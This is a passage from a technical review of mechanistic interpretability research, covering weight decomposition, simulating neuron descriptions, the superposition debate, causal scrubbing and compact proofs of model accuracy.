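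That low similarity is a problem because, if the method finds the model's own mechanisms, different random starts should lead to the same ones. For per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, the average best match was 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a list of subcomponents is one valid description among several, and the stable number of parts does not imply that the method finds the same parts each time.

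### One behaviour spread across several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. A subcomponent of an attention matrix can span all the heads in a layer, so parameter decomposition can identify a behaviour that the heads share.

Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. If the query and key matrices are each written as a sum of subcomponents, the attention score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The model's second layer used 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

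One pair produces most of the attention to recent tokens. Its two members are necessary on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, respectively, and they interact most strongly when the tokens are close together. One head in this layer is a classic "previous token head", with about 60 percent of its attention on the preceding token. The pair's weights are largest in that head but are also substantial in others. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, so studying the previous token head alone would miss part of the mechanism. Removing any other query subcomponent made little difference.

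A rarer behaviour shows that a subcomponent can be active without being causally important. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", but is usually causally important only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "it is likely", and not in "she is". A query affects attention only if an earlier key matches it, and the two keys that match this one respond to "it" and to words like "there". The mechanism is rather crude, and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

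The paper studies three such behaviours in one layer. It does not establish what later layers do with most of the information these heads move.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, editing it should change that job and nothing else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit could not depend on the colon alone, because colons have many other uses. The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but rarely to the same character elsewhere. In one of these, they kept the pattern it reads and replaced the pattern it writes with the direction that raises the score of "o".

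The manual edit worked, but LoRA did better when it had enough examples. LoRA is a standard way to fine-tune a model by adding a small trainable matrix to the existing weights. With 947 examples, it disturbed the rest of the model less than the manual edit did for the same effect on emoticons. With only ten examples, it still did better than the edit on the tokens around each emoticon, but worse on text in general.

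The manual edit needed no training examples, which could be useful when examples are hard to get. But the trained versions here also relied partly on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the emoticons for them. They acknowledge that they picked a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents, and that this was the first editing technique they tried.

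### How much robustness is enough?

The adversary makes only a few adjustments at each training step. When Bushnaq and colleagues let it make more during testing, the decomposition failed.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. At 320 steps, the masked model assigns high probability to wrong tokens, even though the adversary has interfered only with subcomponents that the method classifies as unneeded.

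The authors reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise. Suppose that 1,000 unneeded subcomponents each change some score by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, the effects cancel. With random masks, the total change is typically about 0.09. But an adversary that keeps the 500 upward ones and removes the rest changes the score by 5. Requiring robustness against this would force the method to count all 1,000 as needed on every input, and the explanation would no longer be short.

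They instead propose a practical standard, that a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the ablations people will actually want to make on the texts they care about. For instance, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology is very unlikely to choose the exact combination of ablations that exploits the noise in an unrelated text. They also concede that the unused circuits contribute slightly to the output, so an explanation that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful.

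This standard is sensible for editing, but it does not fully excuse the numbers in the table. The authors had already limited the adversary to the same masks for all 128 test passages, so that it could not tune itself to the noise in a single passage. A combination that ruins the output across the whole batch looks more like a systematic fault. The authors think much greater robustness is achievable, but they do not know how much is needed before explanations of single predictions can add up to an explanation of the whole model, which was the main reason for requiring robustness.

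### Criticism from larger models

The first outside test of the adversarial method on larger models went badly. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the method to one weight matrix in each of three models and gave a language model the same kind of odd-one-out test, this time with five texts, so guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
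|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Ignoring low causal importances had helped in the original study, but it left the scores for the two larger models near chance. Cao and colleagues also tried to change particular features of a matrix's output by deleting the subcomponents that seemed to affect them most. In Qwen3-8B, this was no more precise than deleting random subcomponents, but with their own method it was 6.7 times as precise.

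Their method ties each rank-one piece to a feature of the model's activations, so that the piece is active exactly when the feature is. Training makes the active pieces reproduce the matrix's own output rather than the model's final output, which they argue is too distant a signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. They also show that a transcoder, which has a read pattern and a write pattern for each feature, is a special case of this scheme, so decomposing activations and decomposing weights are less distinct than they first appear.

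The comparison may understate how well the older method works. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model at once and trained on about 13 billion tokens, whereas Cao and colleagues decomposed single matrices and trained on 2 billion. Bushnaq and colleagues also warned that the penalty on causal importance usually needs adjusting for each model, but Cao and colleagues used the same penalty for all three of theirs. They report that adjusting it automatically did not change their conclusions. Even if the comparison is unfair, the older method does not yet work on larger models without expert tuning.

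Their alternative does not require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, because adding these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. Without them, the training does not rule out a sophisticated lookup table. The editing test offers some protection because it deletes pieces from the original weights, but readable pieces still may not be the ones the model uses.

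### Decomposing only what one task needs

Another way to handle larger models is to decompose only part of them. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) adapted the adversarial method to a chosen set of texts. On these texts, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output without the remainder. On all other texts, the remainder stays fully on, so it can absorb every mechanism that the chosen texts do not use. Including the other texts also discourages subcomponents that work on the chosen texts but disrupt the model's output elsewhere.

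They first extracted the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model with only these parts had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it tended to default to predicting "the". The higher divergence on other languages shows that the parts are largely specific to CSS, although 0.6 is not a small divergence.

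They then studied only two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", in a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting its token tables. Programmers usually complete these lines with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to the two completions stopped the model from producing them and barely changed its predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01). When the researchers ran the older method on the same two lines alone, removing any subcomponent it found had large side effects on other text.

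Vigouroux and Sharkey also exchanged the output patterns of two pairs of subcomponents, one for each completion, without changing which inputs the subcomponents respond to. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", even within ordinary code, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is a better test than the emoticon edit because it required predicting the effect of rewiring two mechanisms, and the subcomponents had not been trained for such a change. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they did not select this result from many attempts.

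Two memorised abbreviations are about as easy a target as there is in a language model, and the model is still tiny by current standards. The method can also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, as with max(a, b), the decomposition can reproduce the output with one and leave the other in the remainder. The explanation would then pass every test on the chosen texts, but using it to delete the behaviour from the model might not work.

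## Predicting a model's computation from descriptions of its neurons

So far, the main test of whether a component is readable has been to show a language model a few texts and ask which one does not activate the component. A component can pass with a vague description, because the test doesn't require anyone to work out exactly when it is active or how strongly. A stricter test is to replace the component's activations with ones predicted from its description. Researchers write a description of each component and give it to a simulator, usually another language model, which sees the text but not the component's activations. They then put the simulator's predictions into the original model and measure how much the loss rises.

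Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 at "train" and 3 at "platform" in "The train left the platform", and its description is "railway words". A simulator would probably predict both activations roughly correctly. But it might also predict 3 at "platform" in a text about a political party's platform, where the true activation is 0. If that prediction replaced the true activation, the model would receive railway information in a sentence about politics. This mistake could raise the loss, though the odd-one-out test would rarely catch it.

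### Patterns instead of sentences

Gao and colleagues tried this test in their 2024 work on autoencoders. They wanted to know how much performance a model loses when it uses only the parts people can interpret. Running the model on reconstructed activations does not measure this loss, because the features may not be interpretable. An interpretability score for the features is also not enough, since it does not show how much of the model they explain.

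Simulating features with GPT-4 on enough text was too expensive, so they used patterns of tokens as descriptions. An automatic procedure took a text that activated a feature and found the shortest ending that still produced at least half of the original activation. It then replaced the remaining tokens with padding, one at a time. If the feature stayed active without a token, that position became a wildcard. The resulting patterns resemble the n-gram rules that Nguyen matched to a transformer's predictions.

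Each pattern gives a simulated value s, which they multiplied by a constant to bring it as close as possible to the true activation a:

constant = average of s × a / average of s²

For example, if a pattern predicts 1 on ten tokens but the feature is active on only five of them, with a strength of 2, the constant is (5 × 2) / (10 × 1) = 1. The reconstruction then uses 1 on all ten tokens instead of 2. An unreliable pattern therefore adds less to the reconstruction, which limits the harm from its false positives.

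In GPT-2 small, the patterns explained more of the model than word pairs did. They worked better for larger dictionaries and for autoencoders with fewer active features. The result is modest because word counts recover much of a language model's loss without any knowledge of its internals. The quality of the patterns varied widely. For one feature, 97 percent of the pattern's matches were correct, and the pattern matched 56 percent of the feature's activations. For another, the figures were 6 and 5 percent.

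Researchers can easily overlook false alarms when they mostly check a description on texts where the feature is active. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2023 gave a high score to an explanation for this feature that covers every "stop". Putting the predicted activations into the model penalises both false alarms and missed activations, because both disturb the output.

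### Rewriting one layer in English

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used ordinary sentences to predict how active a transcoder's features would be. They trained the transcoder to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature based on texts that activated it. Llama 3 8B then used the explanation to rate, from zero to ten, how active the feature should be on the last token of a new text. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each, and adjusted the result to a realistic scale. They kept the 32 highest predictions and used the transcoder's decoder to turn them into an output for the layer.

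Testing this on one token from each of 10,000 texts, in one layer of a small model, took about 327 million activation predictions. Using the transcoder with its true activations raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25 percent of the data. When all the activations were predicted from explanations, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15 percent.

Setting the layer's output to zero had a similar effect, so a simulator that ignored the explanations and predicted that every feature was inactive would have done almost as well. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results. Most of the compute score of 10 to 15 percent in this experiment came from the parts of Pythia that were left in place. Without the comparison with zeroing, that score would look respectable next to the 10 percent for GPT-4's autoencoder.

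The descriptions failed mainly because they were not specific enough. Specificity is the share of inactive features that the simulator predicts to be inactive. With 32,736 inactive features per token, a specificity of 99 percent would still produce about 330 false activations, ten times the number of real ones. Reducing the false activations to about 32 would require 99.9 percent. Paulo and Belrose measured an average of around 80 percent, which implies more than 6,500 false activations per token.

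They reduced this problem by calibrating the predictions. For each feature, they replaced every prediction with the true activation of the same rank, so that the feature was active as often as it should be. An average feature is active on one token in 1,024. If the simulator predicts activity on 200 tokens out of 1,024, calibration leaves the feature active only on the token with the highest prediction and sets the other 199 to zero. This removes most false alarms, but it also removes the one correct prediction if the simulator ranked the wrong token highest. Without calibration, the model's loss was about as high as that of a barely trained model.

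Calibration also needs a lot of data. The researchers used 10,000 texts, in which an average feature is truly active only about ten times, so they estimated each cut-off from very few cases. When they instead matched the predictions to the features' real distribution, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer zeroed. They expect that 100,000 texts would have brought calibration close to this result, but they lacked the resources to check. Llama 3 8B was also a weak simulator by current standards. The result is therefore evidence against using one-sentence descriptions with a weak simulator, and a better simulator or longer descriptions might do considerably better.

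### Describing a whole activation

Another approach describes all of a model's activations at one position together, instead of predicting thousands of features separately. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to do this. The first turns a residual-stream activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens, and the second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

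Before this training, the two copies learned to work with ordinary summaries of the preceding text, and this alone explained about 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. Training on reconstruction raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. The researchers also tested whether editing a description would change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back to activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. At a high enough strength, this switched the rhyme to the new theme about half of the time.

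This reconstruction is much better than the Pythia experiment would suggest, but the task is easier. Llama had to predict activations it wasn't given, whereas here the describing model is given the activation and only has to put it into words. Each description applies to one activation, so describing a new text requires running the original model first. The percentages also measure how close the reconstructed activations are to the originals, not how much of the model's performance is preserved.

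Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that mentioned a specific king when the input text was only about that king's dynasty. In some early runs that skipped the training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving, because the two copies had learned a code that people could not read.

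### Describing neurons in a larger model

Neurons have an advantage over transcoder features in this kind of test because they are part of the model and need no reconstruction. Transcoder reconstruction made Pythia perform as if it had been trained on 75 percent less data, even before any activations were replaced with predictions. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9 percent when they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in its experts.

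On the invented training curve used earlier, a 2.9 percent rise would take the loss from 2.0 to 2.058, which corresponds to recovering only 48 percent of the compute. The figure of 92.2 percent also leaves out some neurons. As inneratom-ai points out, the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token but did not remove any from a further expert that processes every token. When that expert is counted, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

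Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model used them to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what a neuron responds to most, but it doesn't show whether they also cover the neuron's less typical activations.

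With a description, the judge could also tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy, since even "stop" would be a good enough description of the "don't stop" feature to pass. An accurate judge can also produce many false positives when few passages activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1 percent of passages and the judge correctly classifies 95 percent of both active and inactive passages. Out of 10,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 active ones but also 495 of the others, so only about one in six flagged passages would be active.

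The test most similar to Paulo and Belrose's was to ablate a neuron and replace its activations with ones simulated from its description. In what Tigges and colleagues call high-activation regimes, this undid 73 percent of the reversible damage.

### The ceiling and the strong-activation regime

The 73 percent is a share of a ceiling, which is the most damage that the test could have restored:

score = damage undone by the simulated activations / most damage that could be undone

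Suppose ablating a neuron does 100 units of damage, and even perfect predictions within the test's limits would undo only 80. Simulated activations that undo 58.4 units then score 73 percent, although 41.6 units of damage remain. Scoring against the 80-unit ceiling makes sense for judging a description, because it doesn't penalize the description for damage that no prediction could have repaired. But readers also need to know the ceiling to work out how much of the neuron's contribution is still missing.

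The regime restricts the score to a neuron's strongest positive and negative activations, those above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which make up about 6 percent of the total. This choice is reasonable because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect on the model there. But they also found that descriptions are more precise for stronger activations, so the score comes from the range where descriptions work best. False alarms on the other 94 percent, the kind of error that ruined the Pythia reconstruction, would not lower it.

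The ablation and simulation tests select different activations, so their results don't together show that descriptions explain 73 percent of a model that has lost only 2.9 percent of its performance. The ablation test keeps the neurons that are strongest on a given token, while the simulation test uses the tokens on which a given neuron is strongest. A neuron whose activations are generally small could be at its own 99th percentile and still be too weak to be kept in the ablation test.

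A score for one neuron also assumes that the rest of the model works normally. Replacing many neurons at once would combine their errors. Suppose 320 neurons each add 1 to a token's score, and each predicted contribution is off by 0.5. If the predictions are equally likely to be too high or too low, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about 9 out of 320. If they are all too high, the total is off by 160. Errors could well lean in one direction, because in the Pythia experiment Llama predicted high activations far too often before calibration.

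Single-neuron tests can also miss neurons that back each other up. In the max(a, b) example, ablating either neuron does no damage, so its description has no lost performance to restore. But bad descriptions of both neurons would still ruin the output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a complete simulation would also have to predict which experts process each token, and neuron descriptions do not cover this.

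### The dispute over superposition

These results are surprising because many researchers had given up on neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In that study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

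Superposition was the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, but the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that there can be other reasons. For instance, two neurons could represent trains with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and recipes with (0.8, −0.6). These directions are perpendicular, so the two neurons have enough room for both concepts, but the first neuron still responds to both because neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

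Cammarata, who is also at Goodfire, argues that superposition was never needed to explain the classic examples. In the example that introduced the idea, a car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought it stored the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

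Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the retrained network were. This is strong evidence that the network did not need uninterpretable neurons to do its task. It is weaker evidence about what the original neurons were doing, since the retrained network may have learned a different solution.

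Comparing versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes tests superposition more directly. If networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons, smaller versions should have more mixed neurons. Cammarata instead found that smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. The toy network, by contrast, stored five features as a pentagon, but its features were made up, so no broader concept like "car" could cover them. Both results could be right if networks merge related concepts first and use superposition only when they cannot.

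For language models, Cammarata's estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The estimates treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, since the two often have different roles. Roughly 90 percent of the halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Most of the apparent exceptions were cases of what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

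These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and says the result changes with how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A chain of small steps could also connect almost any two concepts, so that hardly any neuron would count as mixed. Prediction is a useful check on this. The description "the letters 'iy', and phrases that mean the same as 'diy'" is strange, but a simulator can use it, and we can tell from the loss whether it works.

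### What a neuron adds to the model

Shone and Dunlap, in work for a fellowship at Anthropic, suggest that neurons looked confusing partly because researchers described what activates them instead of what they add to the model. Neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts when judged by what they add, which is the source of the earlier figure of at most about 1 percent.

One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its role is clear from this output, but an automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

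They also looked at two other common objections to studying neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore spread across many neurons but still interpretable, which fits Arora and colleagues' circuit for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

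The 1 percent figure measures what a neuron adds at one moment, so it does not show that anybody could predict when the neuron will be active. A simulator might predict the John neuron very well from the description "active when the answer is John", but only if it can already name the author of the fourth Gospel. The description would then pass the test without explaining how Llama finds the answer, because the simulator would find the answer itself. A low loss after simulation therefore shows that people know what the neurons represent, without showing that they know how the network computes it.

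A model can also have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. An MLP layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Each neuron could have a single clear role while its output overlapped with many others in the stream. Researchers could then describe the neurons one by one but would still have to deal with interference between them, as in the one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights.

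### Which texts and which models

Any score for a description depends on the texts used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's results but argues that an explanation's value lies in predicting behaviour in new situations, and asks which texts the results came from. The post proposes harder texts, including random patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. It also suggests checking whether an explanation reveals more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. Reading the prompt would be a useful baseline for simulation, because a capable simulator could predict some activations correctly from the text, even with a poor description or none.

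The objection applies especially to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because each expert receives only the tokens that the model sends to it. Neurons in an expert that received only computer code could look specialised just because the inputs were so similar. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own assignments, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

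Outsiders also cannot repeat these experiments on the leading companies' models, because the architectures are private. testingthewaters thinks it's fairly reasonable to expect at least some of the methods to work on those models. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it makes independent tests more valuable. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90 percent claim.

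Shone and Dunlap (2026), working outside Goodfire, ran a practical test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons using each neuron's description, the passages that activate it most, and what it adds to the output. They then used these neurons to detect harmful text, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Detecting harmful text is much easier than reproducing a model's predictions, but the neurons were tested on texts that nobody had used to choose them.

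## Testing a complete explanation by random swaps and by proof

A complete explanation of a neural network has to describe what its neurons do, how they work together, and what happens at each step between the input and the output. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests these claims together by randomly swapping activations wherever the explanation implies that a swap should make no difference. Compact proofs are a stricter test, because researchers have to use the explanation to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy.

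### Causal scrubbing on a small network

*Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood published in 2022, introduces the method with a small network that takes three numbers. Units A, B and C process the numbers, and unit D combines their results into an answer of true or false. The loss depends on how well D matches the correct answer for each input. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second number is, and D is true if at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and C should not affect D.

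If this is right, many activations are interchangeable. For example, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so one should be able to run the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4). Causal scrubbing makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis allows in a single run, working back from the output:

1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer. D should be true.
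2. Pick another input for which D should be true, such as (1, 9, 2). For this input, A's check should fail and B's should succeed.
3. For A, pick an input whose first number is also 3 or less, such as (2, 7, 5). Only the 2 should matter, so take the second and third numbers from yet another input.
4. For B, pick an input whose second number is above 3, such as (0, 4, 8), and again take the other two numbers from elsewhere.
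5. For C, use its activation on any input at all.
6. Compute D from these activations, and calculate the loss using the correct answer from step 1.

At this point, no part of the network has received the original input. If the hypothesis is correct, D should still be true, and the average loss over many runs should match the network's normal loss. But if A actually responds to the sum of the first two numbers, the swaps will remove information it uses, and the loss will usually rise.

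The test checks only which inputs a component treats as equivalent, not how its activation represents the result. A related approach, causal abstraction, changes a value in both the explanation and the network and checks whether their outputs still agree. Geiger (2025) developed a general theory of causal abstraction that covers causal scrubbing.

This test favors vague hypotheses. If someone claims only that every part of the network matters, no swaps are allowed, so the loss cannot change and the score is perfect. A score is therefore informative only if readers also know how much detail the hypothesis contains.

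### Tests on two small transformers

Redwood applied the method to a standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. Suppose a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", with "Dursley" split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". On this account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of the first "ley" contains a record of "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer uses that record to locate the first "ley" and copies it as the prediction.

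*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports tests of this account in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The researchers selected text positions where induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and running only the induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213. They reported their scores as shares of this 0.053 increase.

The standard account includes separate claims about what an induction head searches for, what it compares this with and what it copies. Tested one at a time, these claims recovered 51, 79 and 90 percent of the difference. Tested together, they recovered only 35 percent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times.

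| Version of the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, but ignore how their attention varies between texts | 62% |
| Let the induction heads match up to three tokens in a row | 76% |
| Let four first-layer heads vary their attention freely | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

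The researchers preferred the last version despite its lower score because it makes a more specific claim about what the first-layer heads do, though they did not consider it fully specific or fully understandable to people. The 86 percent is a share of what two heads contribute on selected tokens, not of the model's overall performance.

The other test used a three-layer transformer that judges whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced. It is almost always right, with a loss of 0.0003. The researchers thought that two heads checked whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checked whether any closing bracket came too early. This hypothesis scored 88 percent. The researchers could not tell from this score which check they had missed. It rose to 93 percent when they added that the first two heads also check whether the sequence starts with an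 opening bracket.

More detailed claims about how the heads get their information lowered the score. The most detailed hypothesis, which can combine pieces of 51 different inputs in a single run, is the one mentioned earlier that scored 72 percent. Its loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.573 from always giving "balanced" a probability of 0.26, the share of sequences that are balanced. Against the baseline Redwood used, a loss of 4.30 from shuffling the correct answers, that constant guess would score 87 percent.

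The scrubbed network gave the right answer for 82 percent of sequences, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced", so it kept some useful information. But it assigned very high probability to its wrong answers, which raises the loss sharply. One of the researchers expected that rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. That seems likely, but if so, neither the 72 percent nor the raw loss shows clearly how good the explanation is.

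### What random swaps can miss

A false hypothesis can pass if the errors it causes cancel out on average, as in the earlier example of a network that adds four numbers. Swaps can also remove errors that the network makes. Suppose two parts of a network always add the same error to the output, either both 1 or both −1, with equal probability. The total error is 2 or −2, so the squared error is always 4. If the hypothesis treats the two errors as unrelated noise, causal scrubbing takes them from different inputs. They then cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. The scrubbed network looks better than the original because the hypothesis overlooks a connection between the two parts.

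Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish hypotheses that allow the same swaps. If every text in the dataset mentions both a train and a station, or neither, then "A detects trains" and "A detects stations" get identical scores, even though they would make different predictions about a new text that mentions only a station. Similarly, a hypothesis with a single step called "sort the list" gets the same score whichever sorting method the network uses. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to include the intermediate steps in the hypothesis.

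Some claims are hard to test because the data contain too few suitable inputs. If the claim is that a component represents an exact quantity, the method swaps the component's activation only between inputs with exactly the same value of that quantity, and the data may contain no such pair.

*Causal scrubbing* suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis wherever they change the result most. In the example of the two errors, the adversary could specify that both must come from the same input. The average squared error would return to 4, revealing the missing connection. Bushnaq and colleagues later built a similar search into their method for decomposing weights.

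Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood researchers, initially thought the scores were easy to interpret but wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The poor results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris now doubts that anybody can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models and recommends judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. However, another researcher reported in the same discussion that an explanation of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. This suggests the method does not give every explanation a low score.

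### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a test in which errors in an explanation cannot go undetected by cancelling out. Researchers use their explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would always prove such a bound, but that takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls these two qualities accuracy and simplicity, and notes that they conflict.

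The proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value. Suppose the explanation shows that, for a group of inputs, the main mechanism puts the right answer's score at least 3 points ahead of any other. If the unexplained parts can reduce this lead by at most 2 points, the network must be right on the whole group, so there is no need to run it on those inputs. If they could reduce the lead by 4 points, the proof has to count the whole group as wrong, even if those parts actually help.

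Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these models from different random starts, and the models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

All the networks work in roughly the same way. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. For the input (10, 40, 41, 7), it therefore gives about 77 percent of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so 41 gets the highest score.

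The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, which use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the amounts of work rounded to powers of 2.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |

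The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of the information it copies. For example, it can cover the input (10, 41, 7, 20) by checking simpler versions such as (10, 41, 10, 20) and (7, 41, 7, 20), which have the same largest and last numbers and contain at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all the simpler versions, it must be right on the original. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers. The proof also assumes the least favourable order, since the explanation implies that order hardly matters.

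The head gives little attention to numbers far below the largest one, so the sub-cubic proof handles them together instead of going through all these triples. It assumes that the head copies whichever of those numbers would do the most harm. This proof takes about a sixteenth of the work but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

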